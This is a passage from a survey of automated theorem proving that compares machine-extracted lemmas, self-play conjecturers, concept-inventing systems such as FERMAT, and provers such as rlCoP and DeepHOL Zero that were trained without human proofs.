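3. Score each stored subproof by the number of steps it saves. A subproof of four steps that occurs in 26 places saves 100 steps, because 25 of those places no longer need their own copy.
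4. Rank the subproofs by score, drop those that prove special cases of other results, and use what the top ones prove as lemmas.

With these lemmas as extra axioms, SGCD generated 143 theorems beyond the easy 554. In one run, it generated 56 of the harder theorems in a single step from 12,000 lemmas. The base sets contained almost no proofs of these theorems, so the program reached hard results by reusing parts of easy ones.

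To check whether the score mattered, Wernhard repeated the runs with the lemmas ranked mainly by how short their formulas were. With this ranking, the lemmas added 94 theorems instead of 143. Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues had earlier used machine learning to select from SGCD's lemmas (*Lemmas*, 2023). The selected lemmas improved several provers and helped solve a problem that no system had solved for twenty years.

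Wernhard's other method lets the generator carry out a fixed pattern of several steps at once. This added 116 theorems, many of which the lemmas had also reached. Together, the two methods added 180, for a total of 734 out of 1,374. But Wernhard chose the patterns that occur most often in set.mm's proofs, so only the compression method used no human proofs.

The runs also involved some human selection. Wernhard tried about 100 combinations of lemmas and settings, and reports 13 that together proved many of the harder theorems. The median run added about 31. The test theorems therefore influenced which lemma sets were chosen, but not which lemmas each set contained.

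### What the lemmas did for other provers

Wernhard then gave the lemmas to four established provers that had not been used to choose them. Each prover had an hour and 3.77 gigabytes of memory for each of the 1,374 theorems, and started from the three axioms with or without the lemmas.

| Prover | No lemmas | 100 lemmas | 1,000 lemmas | 12,000 lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire | 1,023 | 1,290 | 1,179 | 1,064 |
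| E | 906 | 893 | 999 | 935 |
| Prover9 | 289 | 353 | 438 | 297 |
| leanCoP | 90 | 527 | 607 | 609 |

With only 100 lemmas, Vampire went from proving 74% of the theorems to 94%. The lemmas brought 267 more theorems, while raising the time limit from ten minutes to an hour in separate runs without lemmas brought only 76, so the gain doesn't seem to come from saving a little time. The two SGCD runs behind these lemmas took about 26 minutes in total, and the same 100 lemmas were used for every problem.

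leanCoP went from 7% to 44%. It works backward from the goal, and when it has proved something along the way, it cannot reuse the result with different substitutions. Vampire, E and Prover9 work forward and store what they derive, so they already make lemmas of their own. It makes sense that the prover with no such store gained the most.

Some of the lemmas were themselves test theorems, or more general versions of them, which makes those problems trivial, but there were too few of these to explain the results. The 100 lemmas covered 62 test theorems, so Vampire solved at least 1,228 others, compared with 1,023 in total before. The 12,000 lemmas covered 254, so leanCoP solved at least 355 others, compared with 90 in total before.

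Larger sets of lemmas sometimes gave worse results. Vampire solved fewer problems with 1,000 lemmas than with 100, and fewer still with 12,000, and E did slightly worse with 100 than with none. The sets came from different base proofs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of lemmas. Still, the results fit the idea that each extra lemma adds options to every search.

### Ten statements out of 17,202

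Gromov and Evdokimov wanted a much smaller store. Their program also combines formulas by condensed detachment, for up to 90 seconds of processor time on one core. In their designated main run, it derived 17,202 different statements, then selected a few with a scoring rule.

A candidate gets a point for each stored proof that contains it, unless an earlier choice already covers that proof. The shorter and more widely applicable candidates also get a point for every step where they could have supplied a premise, even if the program used something else there. The program chooses the highest scorer, rescores the rest, and repeats this until no candidate earns a point. In the main run, it chose ten candidates.

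| Order chosen | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A→(B→(C→D)))→(A→((B→C)→(B→D))) | Axiom 2, used under a condition A |
| 2 | A→(B→(C→A)) | Axiom 1 with one more irrelevant condition |
| 3 | A→(B→B) | B implies B, whatever A is |
| 4 | ((A→(B→C))→(((A→B)→(A→C))→D))→((A→(B→C))→D) | Drop a condition that axiom 2 supplies |
| 5 | A→A | A implies A |
| 6 | A→(B→(C→(D→C))) | Axiom 1 with two irrelevant conditions in front |
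| 7 | (A→(¬B→¬C))→(A→(C→B)) | Axiom 3, used under a condition A |
| 8 | (A→((B→A)→C))→(A→C) | Drop a condition that A already guarantees |
| 9 | (A→(A→B))→(A→B) | Drop a repeated condition |
| 10 | A→(B→((¬C→¬D)→(D→C))) | Axiom 3 with two irrelevant conditions in front |

A→A was included because 39 steps in the run use a special case of it, such as (B→C)→(B→C), although no step cites it directly.

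A few of these could appear in a textbook. Others look like clutter, much like the theorem with an irrelevant condition that helped GPT-5. Surprisingly, two very different rules selected the fourth statement, an odd formula. Gromov and Evdokimov's program stored it because it was useful in many proofs, while Ota and colleagues' program stored it because it was hard to find again. It is also one of the five theorems that GPT-5 took from Ota and colleagues' program.

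### Testing the ten on outside proofs

Gromov and Evdokimov used Aviary, a catalogue of small functions named after birds, to test whether the ten statements help with proofs from elsewhere. Logicians can read each function's type as a statement and the function as a proof of it. Gromov and Evdokimov removed proofs that had already appeared in earlier work or in the programs' own output, which left 30 proofs with a total of 412 steps.

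The ten statements shortened all 30 proofs, saving 90 steps in total. The proof for the function "finch", for example, went from 16 steps to nine. Proving the ten statements from the axioms takes only 27 steps because their proofs share parts, so the net saving is 63 steps, or about 15%.

Gromov and Evdokimov repeated the run from four other random starting states. They also used SGCD to generate a separate collection of theorems and scored it with the same rule.

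| Source | Statements chosen | Steps to prove them | Steps saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 10 | 27 | 90 | 63 |
| Second run | 13 | 22 | 121 | 99 |
| Third run | 14 | 38 | 132 | 94 |
| Fourth run | 23 | 30 | 130 | 100 |
| Fifth run | 18 | 39 | 141 | 102 |
| SGCD | 22 | 28 | 128 | 100 |

The main run made the smallest selection and saved the least. The selection's size doesn't explain this, since SGCD's first ten statements alone saved 115 steps. SGCD also finished generating in less than 40 seconds. So Gromov and Evdokimov's generator has no clear advantage over plain enumeration here, and most of the benefit seems to come from choosing well among theorems that either program can find.

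Their measure is also narrower than Wernhard's. They counted how many steps a stored statement could replace in finished proofs, which doesn't show that a prover would find those proofs faster. Only four of the 30 proofs are of statements that were new to the programs, so the test gives little evidence about new theorems.

### One statement that does most of the work

The first of the ten statements alone shortens 26 of the 30 proofs, saving 52 steps. Its own proof, D(2,D(1,2)), takes only two steps. The other nine statements take 25 more steps to prove and save another 38. Gromov and Evdokimov ran this check after seeing the main results, so they didn't predict the result, but all five of their runs and all three of their SGCD runs had kept the statement.

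It is useful because applying it to axiom 1 gives, in one step, (B→C)→((A→B)→(A→C)), which lets a proof go from A to B to C. Almost any argument needs to chain implications this way, and these axioms don't provide it directly. In a system that allows assumptions, one gets from A to C by using modus ponens twice, so there would be little reason to store the statement.

People had recorded it long before. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem a2d* (1994) states it as a rule. Only four theorems in set.mm cite a2d directly, but one of them extends the idea, and later theorems can cite that one instead. Direct citations are therefore a poor guide to how much a library depends on a result.

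The Aviary proofs probably exaggerate the statement's importance. Gromov and Evdokimov produced them with a standard routine that rewrites every function in terms of two basic ones, S and K, which correspond to axioms 2 and 1. The routine tends to produce the combination S(KS), which is the pattern D(2,D(1,2)). But the routine doesn't explain all of the statement's importance, since the statement also shortens 331 of 475 proofs that SGCD had generated, and the pattern occurs in Wernhard's printed proofs of all 12 generated theorems that Vampire and E had failed to prove within an hour.

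### Machine-made lemmas and human ones

If provers need stored results but don't need people to make them, then lemmas that a program extracts from its own proofs should help a great deal, and they do for these 1,374 theorems. The program needed no human proofs to find the 100 lemmas that Vampire used.

The lemmas also overlap with human ones. Of the 64 that scored highest in the same ranking, half prove theorems in the test set, compared with about one in 100,000 of the results from plain generation. Much of this overlap may arise because useful lemmas tend to be short and people record short theorems. Ranking the candidates by how deeply their formulas are nested, shallowest first, matched human choices even more often near the top of the list. Yet lemmas ranked by formula length, a related measure, helped SGCD less than those ranked by compression. So a store can probably look more like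 a human library without being more useful.

It is still unknown whether human lemmas would have done better. Wernhard didn't give Vampire 100 theorems from set.mm for comparison, or 100 drawn at random from SGCD's output. Because the test problems are themselves set.mm theorems, a fair test of human lemmas would allow only those that come earlier in the library than the theorem to prove. Even then, human lemmas might have an advantage, since the people who wrote the later theorems already had the earlier ones.

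### Outside propositional logic

Both studies stay within propositional logic, where a truth table can settle any statement, but finding short proofs is harder. Logicians know of seven single axioms that can each replace all three. Discher (2026), in *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster*, reports that the best known proofs of a set of target theorems from these axioms take 18,547 steps in total. The best lower bound is 3,913, so much shorter proofs may exist.

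Still, many of the best lemmas in these studies have very short proofs, so a program can find them by brute force and then only has to pick them out from the other theorems. There is no reason to expect this in arithmetic or analysis, where a key lemma may be far beyond what a program could list.

Gromov and Evdokimov began work on a richer system by giving their generator a basis that includes set.mm's axioms for set theory. After about 222 seconds of search, it had 300,000 records. These covered 98 of 919 human statements in the same language, though the starting axioms and definitions already covered 34 of those 98. The smaller collection the program kept for further work lacked even the fact that everything equals itself, which is the most cited entry in Mathlib.

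In a later test, they extended that collection in several ways and set aside 963 of Wernhard's test theorems, excluding ones they had used in development. At the start, the resulting libraries covered between 25 and 44 of these theorems on average. Another minute of growth without a target added fewer than two. The runs were too short to show a limit, but they suggest that undirected growth moves away from the theorems people record.

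### Using set.mm as the standard

Counting matches with set.mm gives every human entry equal weight. The library contains families of near-duplicates, such as syl223anc, syl233anc and syl323anc, which save people from rearranging conditions by hand. Of the test theorems that no prover solved without lemmas, 40 are never cited in the main part of set.mm. A generator loses very little by missing them, but each miss lowers its match count as much as missing A→A would.

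The count also leaves out useful theorems that people never wrote down. A formula that cuts hundreds of steps from other proofs but isn't in set.mm is counted among the millions of results that matched nothing. Prover results are a better test in this respect because they measure a lemma by what it helps to prove, though the theorems to be proved still come from set.mm.

That list of theorems is itself a large amount of human help. Vampire solved 1,023 of the problems with no lemmas, while SGCD generated only 734 of the theorems with all its methods combined. Vampire had up to an hour for each theorem and, more importantly, was given the theorem as its goal. SGCD had no information marking these 1,374 statements as more important than the millions of others it could derive.

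## Choosing what to prove and inventing definitions

A library records which statements and concepts people thought worth keeping. The programs described so far had trouble making such choices. Minimo's conjectures became longer but not deeper, and SGCD generated tens of millions of results with nothing to distinguish the few hundred that people had recorded. None of these programs could introduce a new definition. To make these choices without human guidance, a machine would need a substitute for human taste, and researchers have proposed several.

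### A graph of theorems

Many self-play systems pair a prover with a conjecturer, which proposes statements to prove. Chen and Li worked out conditions that guarantee that such a pair keeps learning. They picture all theorems as points in a graph. A link joins two theorems only if every prover of a given kind, such as every pretrained language model, is about equally likely to prove either one. Training then repeats a simple loop:

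1. Train the prover on theorems whose proofs the system already has.
2. Pick one of those theorems at random and move to a random neighbour.
3. If the prover can prove the neighbour reasonably often, save a proof of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to build a new training set, then go back to step 1.

The guarantee needs five assumptions:

- The system starts with some theorems and their proofs, such as elementary school problems.
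- After training, the prover succeeds at least a fraction p of the time on nearly all theorems of the kind it trained on.
- No prover's success rates on two neighbouring theorems differ by more than p/2.
- The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected.

Suppose p is 0.6. If the prover has learned a theorem, it proves that theorem at least 60% of the time and any neighbour at least 30% of the time. Ten attempts at the neighbour then have about a 97% chance of producing a proof, which can go into the next round of training.

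"Well connected" means that every finite set of theorems has many links leading out of it relative to its size. More precisely, there is a constant κ such that, for every finite set, the sum of the number of links each theorem has is at most κ times the number of links that leave the set. In an infinite tree where each theorem has three neighbours, κ = 3 is enough. No κ works for an infinite line, because a stretch of any length has only two links leading out.

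After t rounds, the number of theorems the prover can prove is at least

c × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

where c depends on the starting theorems and ε is the share of its training theorems that the prover fails to learn. For the tree, with ε close to zero, this guaranteed number grows by about 12% a round and doubles about every six rounds. The guarantee fails if ε is above 1/(2κ²), or about 5.6% for the tree.

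### Exponential growth in clutter

The result is about the number of theorems learned, so a trivial variation counts as much as a breakthrough. Suppose the system starts with 5 = 5, and the conjecturer can make a neighbour by adding zero at the front or end of the left-hand side. The first step gives 0 + 5 = 5 and 5 + 0 = 5. The second gives four statements, including 0 + (5 + 0) = 5, and the twentieth gives more than a million. This tree of statements is connected well enough for the guarantee to apply. A prover could therefore learn exponentially many theorems that show only that adding zero changes nothing.

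Chen and Li recognise this problem, and propose to measure diversity by counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. For example, there might be two clusters of ten theorems each, with every theorem linked to all the others in its cluster and a single link joining the clusters. A prover that can prove six theorems in the first cluster, not including the one linked to the second cluster, has ten theorems within one step, counting those six. A prover that can prove three theorems in each cluster has all 20 within one step, although it can also prove only six.

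This count is hard to optimise directly, so Chen and Li use a substitute. They start from a random theorem in the training set, take a few random steps, and measure how evenly the end points are spread over the graph. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, the end points after one step score about 0.5 for the first prover's theorems and about 0.97 for the second's.

Chen and Li then design a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the graph. The benefit is clearest when theorems form large, tight clusters. Suppose each cluster has 100 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of four other clusters. A conjecturer that picks neighbours at random leaves its cluster about 4% of the time, because only four of its 103 options lead out. Chen and Li's conjecturer leaves about 80% of the time. They prove an advantage of this kind only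 for a special class of very regular graphs, though they think it plausible for other clustered graphs.

The measure helps less with the sums of zeros. As Chen and Li note, any finite set of theorems in a well-connected graph counts as diverse, because so many others surround it. The tree of these sums is well connected, so a collection of them would count as diverse too. The measure can detect clutter in a tight cluster with few ways out, but not clutter that keeps branching. It measures how much of the graph is within reach. Whether that corresponds to a variety of ideas depends on how someone drew the links.

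### What an untrained network would lack

A network with random weights could probably meet the assumption about starting theorems, since a program can list short proofs from the axioms. The assumption that neighbours are similar in difficulty is harder to meet. For example, n + succ(m) = succ(n + m) is an axiom in the Natural Number Game, while the nearly identical succ(n) + m = succ(n + m) needs induction. A network that has not yet learned to use induction will always prove the first and never the second, so they can't be neighbours. The assumption has to hold for every prover the training might produce. If that includes every network from random weights onward, many links that would be valid for pretrained models have to be removed, and the graph may no longer be well connected.

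Listing a theorem's neighbours is also difficult, because every point in the graph must be a true statement. A pretrained language model can make an educated guess at a related theorem because it has seen many. The statements from Minimo's untrained network were always well-formed, but many were false. A program could instead find neighbours by applying rules of inference to the theorem. The results would always be true, but they might be much easier or harder than the original theorem.

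The assumption about training is less of a problem in principle, but the number of examples needed depends on the kind of network and could be very large for one that starts with no knowledge of mathematics. So the result better explains how self-play can expand a system's existing knowledge than how a system could acquire that knowledge from axioms.

### Programs that invent definitions

Chen and Li's conjecturer moves around a graph of theorems in a fixed language, but mathematicians also change the language by defining new concepts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define new concepts too. FERMAT builds on work going back to the 1970s.

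Douglas Lenat's program AM (1977) explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. The main criticism is that much of what AM found was already implicit in what Lenat had given it. He wrote the rules knowing the mathematics they were supposed to lead to. AM also stored concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language so well suited to elementary mathematics that a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. Lenat later gave Lisp much of the credit for what AM found.

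HR (2000), by Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, replaced AM's long list of rules with a few general ones for making concepts and some simple formulas for judging them. FERMAT borrows this design. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, for example that two concepts are equivalent or that nothing satisfies a given definition. A separate prover then tries to settle each conjecture. For number theory, FERMAT uses Z3, an established automated prover.

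The definition rules can get from counting to prime numbers in five steps:

| New concept | Rule | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| x + n | Repeat a function | Start at x and take the next number n times |
| x × n | Repeat a function | Start at 0 and add x, n times |
| k divides n | "There exists" | Some number q satisfies q × k = n |
| Number of divisors of n | Count | How many numbers k divide n |
| n is prime | Fix a value | The number of divisors of n is 2 |

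Each step is simple, but at every point the program could do many other things. It could count the numbers whose successor is 5, or define the numbers that don't equal themselves. It needs some way to tell which concepts to develop further.

### Scoring concepts against a textbook

Tsoukalas and colleagues let a program look for that too. They collected 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book, ranging from basic properties of divisibility to the Goldbach conjecture. They made a similar list of 67 for a finite field, in this case a system of only 27 numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A run earns one point for each listed item it rediscovers.

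Their method, EvoAbstract, has a language model write short Python programs that score how interesting a concept is. Each program guides several runs of FERMAT and is scored by the points those runs earn. EvoAbstract then gives the language model some of the best programs, and the model writes new ones. Every eight rounds, another call to the language model picks out useful pieces of the successful programs and stores them for reuse. EvoAbstract therefore builds a small library, but of ways to judge mathematics rather than of mathematics itself. Without the storage step, it is essentially the earlier method FunSearch.

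The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run. The first set of runs started with only zero, the successor function and equality. The second started with addition, multiplication, divisibility and a few other basics. The third started with zero, one and the generators of the finite field.

| How concepts were chosen | From successor | From arithmetic | Finite field |
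|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's preference for concepts with few construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five HR formulas, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o's programs, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o's programs, best of 64 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The evolved programs beat the hand-written formulas, slightly when starting from successor and by more than a factor of two when starting from arithmetic. Storing pieces for reuse made no clear difference. EvoAbstract was behind FunSearch from two of the three starting points and slightly ahead from arithmetic, where its results varied widely between the four repetitions. It tended to improve quickly and then stall, which Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute to the language model becoming locked into the pieces it had already stored.

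The comparison with HR may not be entirely fair. HR's novelty formula did no better than chance, but the version printed in the paper gives higher scores to concepts that share their examples with many other concepts, which is the opposite of novelty.

Even the best average for runs that started from arithmetic covers only about 13% of the list. Runs that started from successor reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Runs that started from arithmetic also reached powers and prime numbers, but by then they had usually accumulated so many other concepts that they did little with the primes. The runs also found few of the listed conjectures, since there are usually only a few correct ways to state one.

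### Where the human guidance enters

FERMAT gets a lot of help from people, even though it does not need human proofs. Its rules for making definitions come from HR, whose designers knew what mathematical definitions look like. This probably explains why even random choices rediscover four or five textbook items in a minute. The evolved programs also depend heavily on their starting concepts, and they found more than twice as many items when they began with arithmetic.

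GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of mathematics, but that general knowledge seems to have contributed little by itself. Its programs were on average only slightly better than chance. The large gains came from repeatedly testing programs against the list and keeping the ones that did well. The final programs' taste therefore seems to come mostly from the list, which people chose.

The final scores came from the same list. The experiment shows that a short program can steer a search towards a particular set of human concepts after feedback about them, but not that it would recognise a good concept missing from the list. One could test this by evolving a program on number theory and then using it in the finite field, or by leaving half of the textbook's concepts out of the reward and counting how many of the omitted concepts the program finds.

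### Compression as a measure of worth

A measure of a theorem's worth that doesn't rely on a textbook would avoid this problem. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, suggest that a good library is short and allows as many provable statements as possible to be proved in a few steps. A theorem's worth is then how much adding it improves the library. Suppose "a few" means three moves in the logic that Ota and colleagues use. Adding A→A to the library allows B→(A→A) to be proved within three moves, so A→A gets credit for that theorem and for every other theorem it brings within three moves.

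Because the measure accounts for length, joining theorems with "and" gains nothing. A thousand theorems joined this way would count as a single theorem, but it would take about as many symbols as the thousand did separately.

The phrase "as many provable statements as possible" causes difficulty because worthless statements multiply quickly. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give an example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Joining every pair of ten theorems with "and" gives about 100 new theorems, doing the same to those gives 10,000, and a third round gives 100 million. If every provable statement counts equally, a theorem's worth will depend mostly on how much it helps to prove statements like these. To prevent this, someone has to decide how much each statement counts. Giving less weight to long statements is a natural choice, but a statement's length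 depends on the definitions available, as with the set.mm theorem that is short only when "and" is available.

Barkeshli and colleagues discuss several other measures. One compares the length of a theorem's shortest proof with the length of its statement, as Aksenov and colleagues also suggest. Others look at a theorem's position in the network of proofs. An important theorem might be a hub that many later results depend on, or a bottleneck that connects two fields, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For definitions, they point to a formula from research on program libraries:

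worth of a definition = cost of the collection now − cost of the definition − cost of the collection rewritten with it

If a collection of proofs takes 1,000 symbols and a 20-symbol definition shortens them to 700, the definition is worth the net saving of 280 symbols.

This is easy to compute, but the result depends on the collection. In a collection full of padded sums, an abbreviation for "add zero three times" would score highly. A program that judged definitions by how well they compressed its own output could end up with definitions that mainly abbreviate clutter. Applied to Mathlib, the same formula would favour definitions that shorten what people have already written.

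These proposals raise the question of whether a theorem's importance is a property of mathematics itself or depends on the people who study it. Barkeshli and colleagues hope that some of this importance could be determined from the network of all possible proofs, without reference to people. But they don't assume that it can, and they compare the history of mathematics to the evolution of life, where general laws and chance events both shape the outcome.

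### Beautiful theorems and useful ones

Vallander tested a much simpler definition of interest. It scores a theorem's beauty by dividing the number of different symbols by the total number of symbols, counting all variables as the same symbol. Euler's identity, written as e^(π×i) = −1, has eight symbols, all different, so it scores 1. The equation 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 has seven symbols but only four different ones, so it scores 0.57. A theorem scores zero if the program already has that theorem, or a more general version of the theorem or of any part of it.

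The program then credits a theorem for each beautiful theorem it helps to derive. A setting controls how much of this credit passes back to earlier theorems in the chain. To find which ranking was most useful, Vallander took a large pool of theorems that had earned some credit, gave the program the top 2,000 under each ranking, and counted how many beautiful theorems it then found.

| How the 2,000 theorems were chosen | Propositional logic | Logic with arithmetic |
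|---|---|---|
| Credit almost entirely for direct results | 14,656 | 11,582 |
| Full credit for everything further down the chain | 2,268 | 3,142 |
| Beauty | 5,109 | 268 |
| Shortness | 2,519 | 3,189 |
| At random | 3,921 | 1,091 |

In arithmetic, the most beautiful theorems were much less useful than randomly selected ones for finding other beautiful theorems. Many were isolated facts, for example that 1 divides every number. The most useful theorems included x × y = y × x and x + 0 = x, which apply almost everywhere. So a program that stored whatever scored highest for interest could end up with a poor library.

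Vallander had expected some theorems to be breakthroughs whose benefits appeared many steps later. None were, and crediting theorems for distant results made the ranking worse. This may reflect the program more than mathematics, because the program combined theorems at random and recorded only one derivation of each.

Vallander's neural networks recognised useful theorems with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With their guidance, the program found roughly four times as many different beautiful theorems. But many of the theorems that counted as beautiful were not what Vallander had in mind. The program produced many statements like "if 1 + 1 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 5", which is true because anything follows from a false statement. The formula can reject this one only after the program has proved that 1 + 1 is not 3, and there are infinitely many such facts to prove.

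### Tests that rely on agreement with people

The tests of interest described so far mostly measure agreement with people. FERMAT earns points for concepts that appear in a textbook, and Wernhard counted matches with set.mm. Vallander chose a formula for beauty partly because it favours Euler's identity, which came first in a magazine's poll on the most beautiful theorems. A language model trained on human writing judged the theorems that UseFor produced. Barkeshli and colleagues also used language models to grade five discovery systems against ten criteria.

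One objection is that tests like these can't show whether a machine can choose well without human guidance. Like the count of set.mm matches, they leave out useful inventions that people never wrote down. A program might also score well because its designers steered it towards the answers.

Vampire's gains from Wernhard's lemmas and UseFor's counts of reuse depend less directly on human opinion. But people chose the theorems Vampire had to prove, and reuse within a program's own output can be high even if the output is clutter.

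Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a test that would need much less human judgment. The tester chooses a class of problems with a short definition, draws problems from it at random, and checks whether the system gets better at solving them. Their main example is Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions. For instance, x² + y² = 4z + 3 has no solution, but trying one set of numbers after another can never prove this. A system that had invented remainders could prove it in a few lines. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2, while the right-hand side leaves 3. The same concept settles many other equations, so inventing it would raise the system's score even if the tester had never heard of remainders.

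People would still choose the class of problems, but that is one decision rather than a list of 180 concepts. The test could also directly compare human and machine concepts by counting how many equations the same prover solved with each. Barkeshli and colleagues described the basic test but did not run it.

Another reply is that agreement with people can be informative if nobody built it in. If a measure such as compression, defined without reference to human mathematics, gave high scores to the theorems people have recorded and low scores to other provable statements nearby, that would be evidence that human choices follow something in mathematics itself. Barkeshli and colleagues propose to look for this by having programs explore slightly beyond what people have formalized and comparing the results with what is already in the libraries. They suggest that if no such measure works, mathematics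 may be more like art or engineering, and a program would have to understand people before it could tell which theorems matter to them.

They also write that we ultimately care about discoveries that help or interest people. That is a good reason to measure agreement in a system meant to work with mathematicians. Agreement is less relevant to whether a prover needs human concepts, because a definition that no mathematician would find interesting could still make hard theorems easier to prove.

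## Keeping human statements but withholding human proofs

Choosing what to prove and what to define is hard for programs, so several research groups left both choices to people and withheld only the proofs. Their provers practised on theorems from human libraries but had to find every proof themselves. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and newer provers are far stronger, but the older results still matter because they show the effect of removing only one kind of human input.

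The three best-known systems of this kind are rlCoP, DeepHOL Zero and TacticZero. Each outperformed the provers its developers chose for comparison, but only the DeepHOL Zero experiments included a prover trained on human proofs.

### Practice against human search rules

*Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) used 32,524 problems from the Mizar Mathematical Library, another large human library. Each problem consisted of a statement and the facts to prove it from, so the prover didn't have to search the library for relevant results. Other automated provers had already solved every problem in the set.

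Their system, rlCoP, is a modified version of leanCoP, the backward-working prover that gained the most from Wernhard's lemmas. leanCoP assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. Each step either closes an open goal or replaces it with new ones, and leanCoP normally tries all the shorter proofs before any longer one. Kaliszyk and colleagues removed that rule, which left a program that chose its steps at random. They then added a search like AlphaZero's, which picks the step with the highest score:

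score = average value so far + 2 × p × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the step, N is the number of times it has visited the current position, and p is a learned estimate of how promising the step is. Suppose two steps both have p = 0.5. The search has tried the first 90 times, with an average value of 0.5, and the second 10 times, with an average of 0.3. The first scores about 0.73. The second scores about 0.98 because the search has tried it fewer times, so the search tries it next. After 2,000 trials, the search commits to one step and starts again from the resulting position.

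The program learned p from how often earlier searches had chosen similar steps, and learned the value of a position from whether similar positions had led to proofs. Kaliszyk and colleagues trained it on 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

| Prover, with 200,000 steps per problem | Solved, out of 3,252 unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 431 |
| Search without learning | 804 |
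| leanCoP's usual search | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after practice | 1,624 |

The trained program solved 42% more problems than the usual search. It took about four times as long per step, but the extra time probably doesn't explain the gain, because giving the usual search 20 times as many steps on a smaller set of problems raised its score by only 18%.

The baseline was a set of search rules written by people. The result shows that a prover can beat those rules by practicing on human statements, but not what human proofs would have added, because no version of the prover learned from them.

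In *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover*, Zombori, Urban and Brown (2020) built a successor to rlCoP called plCoP. They found that rlCoP had been learning a lot of noise from failed attempts, and that plCoP did significantly better when its policy learned only from successful ones. Minimo's hindsight relabelling avoids this problem by keeping only the part of a failed attempt that proves something.

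### Finding premises without examples

Much of the difficulty of proving theorems in a large library is deciding which earlier results to use. In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) worked with the library of HOL Light, a proof assistant. At each step, their prover chose from a few tactics and about 10,000 earlier theorems and definitions, known as premises. A human proof helps greatly with this choice because it identifies the premises that matter.

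A prover without human proofs can easily get stuck at the start. An untrained network chooses premises almost at random, so it proves very few theorems and learns little from the proofs it finds. In one experiment, the prover stalled this way and proved only 7% of the theorems in the evaluation set.

DeepHOL Zero, which Bansal and colleagues call "Zero Explore", avoids this by also looking up premises that share unusual symbols with the goal. One of the library's theorems states that if the frontier of a set is an "absolute neighbourhood retract", then so is its closure. Other theorems that mention absolute neighbourhood retracts are more likely to help than theorems that merely contain "for all". The lookup therefore gives each symbol a weight:

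weight = log(number of theorems ÷ number of theorems that contain the symbol)

In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol that appears in all of them has a weight of log 1, or 0. One that appears in 100 has a weight of log 100, or about 4.6. The lookup scores each premise by the weights of the symbols it shares with the goal, with a correction so that long theorems don't score higher just because they contain more symbols. Search engines have long used the same method, called tf-idf, to match documents to queries.

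The prover then learns from its guesses:

1. The network lists the premises it rates highest, and the lookup adds some of its own.
2. The prover tries a tactic with the whole list.
3. If this leads to a proof, the program removes the premises one at a time and reruns the step. It drops any premise that made no difference.
4. The network trains on the remaining premises as good choices and on the dropped ones as bad choices.

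This works because a few useless premises rarely do harm. Bansal and colleagues added random premises to steps from human proofs. One common tactic, which calls a small automated prover, still succeeded 97% of the time with four extra premises, but only 6% with 32. Another, which rewrites expressions, still gave its original result 73% of the time with 32.

On average, the lookup's top 128 suggestions contained only 31% of the premises that people had used. But the prover needs only an occasional success to start learning, and the network soon does better than the lookup. When Bansal and colleagues let the lookup choose all the premises throughout training, the prover solved 43% of the theorems at least once, compared with 64% when the network chose some of them.

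### What the human proofs were worth

Bansal and colleagues tested several versions of the prover on 3,225 theorems that it had not practised on.

| What the prover learned from | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Its own proofs, without the lookup | 7.0% |
| Its own proofs, with the lookup (DeepHOL Zero) | 56.3% |
| Human proofs and its own, without the lookup | 59.5% |
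| Human proofs and its own, with the lookup | 59.9% |

DeepHOL Zero beat a prover from an earlier study that had the same network design but learned only by imitating human proofs. However, the two provers differed in how much they practiced as well as in their access to human proofs. The imitator had no practice, while DeepHOL Zero's practice took more than 25 years of processor time, spread over 2,000 processors.

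The fairest comparison is between the two versions that had both practice and the lookup, since they differ only in whether they also learned from human proofs. Learning from human proofs raised the share of theorems proved by 3.6 percentage points, or about 116 theorems. That is a small gain for the work of formalizing more than 10,000 proofs. Bansal and colleagues fixed the share of human proofs in the training mix at 70%, and a different share might have made the gain larger or smaller.

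In the table, the lookup raised the result from 7% to 56% when human proofs were withheld, but made almost no difference when they were included. This suggests that human proofs and the lookup help in much the same way, by directing the learner to relevant premises until it can find them for itself.

The DeepHOL Zero experiment didn't exclude human proofs entirely. Bansal and colleagues considered three versions of the lookup and kept the one that best matched the premises people had used in their proofs, though this probably gave the prover little help.

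### Learning when to turn back

Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) used a related proof assistant, HOL4, in *TacticZero*. They collected 1,342 theorems from its core library and used 80% for training. They gave the prover the statements, a short list of tactics and the earlier theorems it could cite, but no proofs. The network that turned formulas into numbers had also trained on 4,360 definitions and theorem statements from the library.

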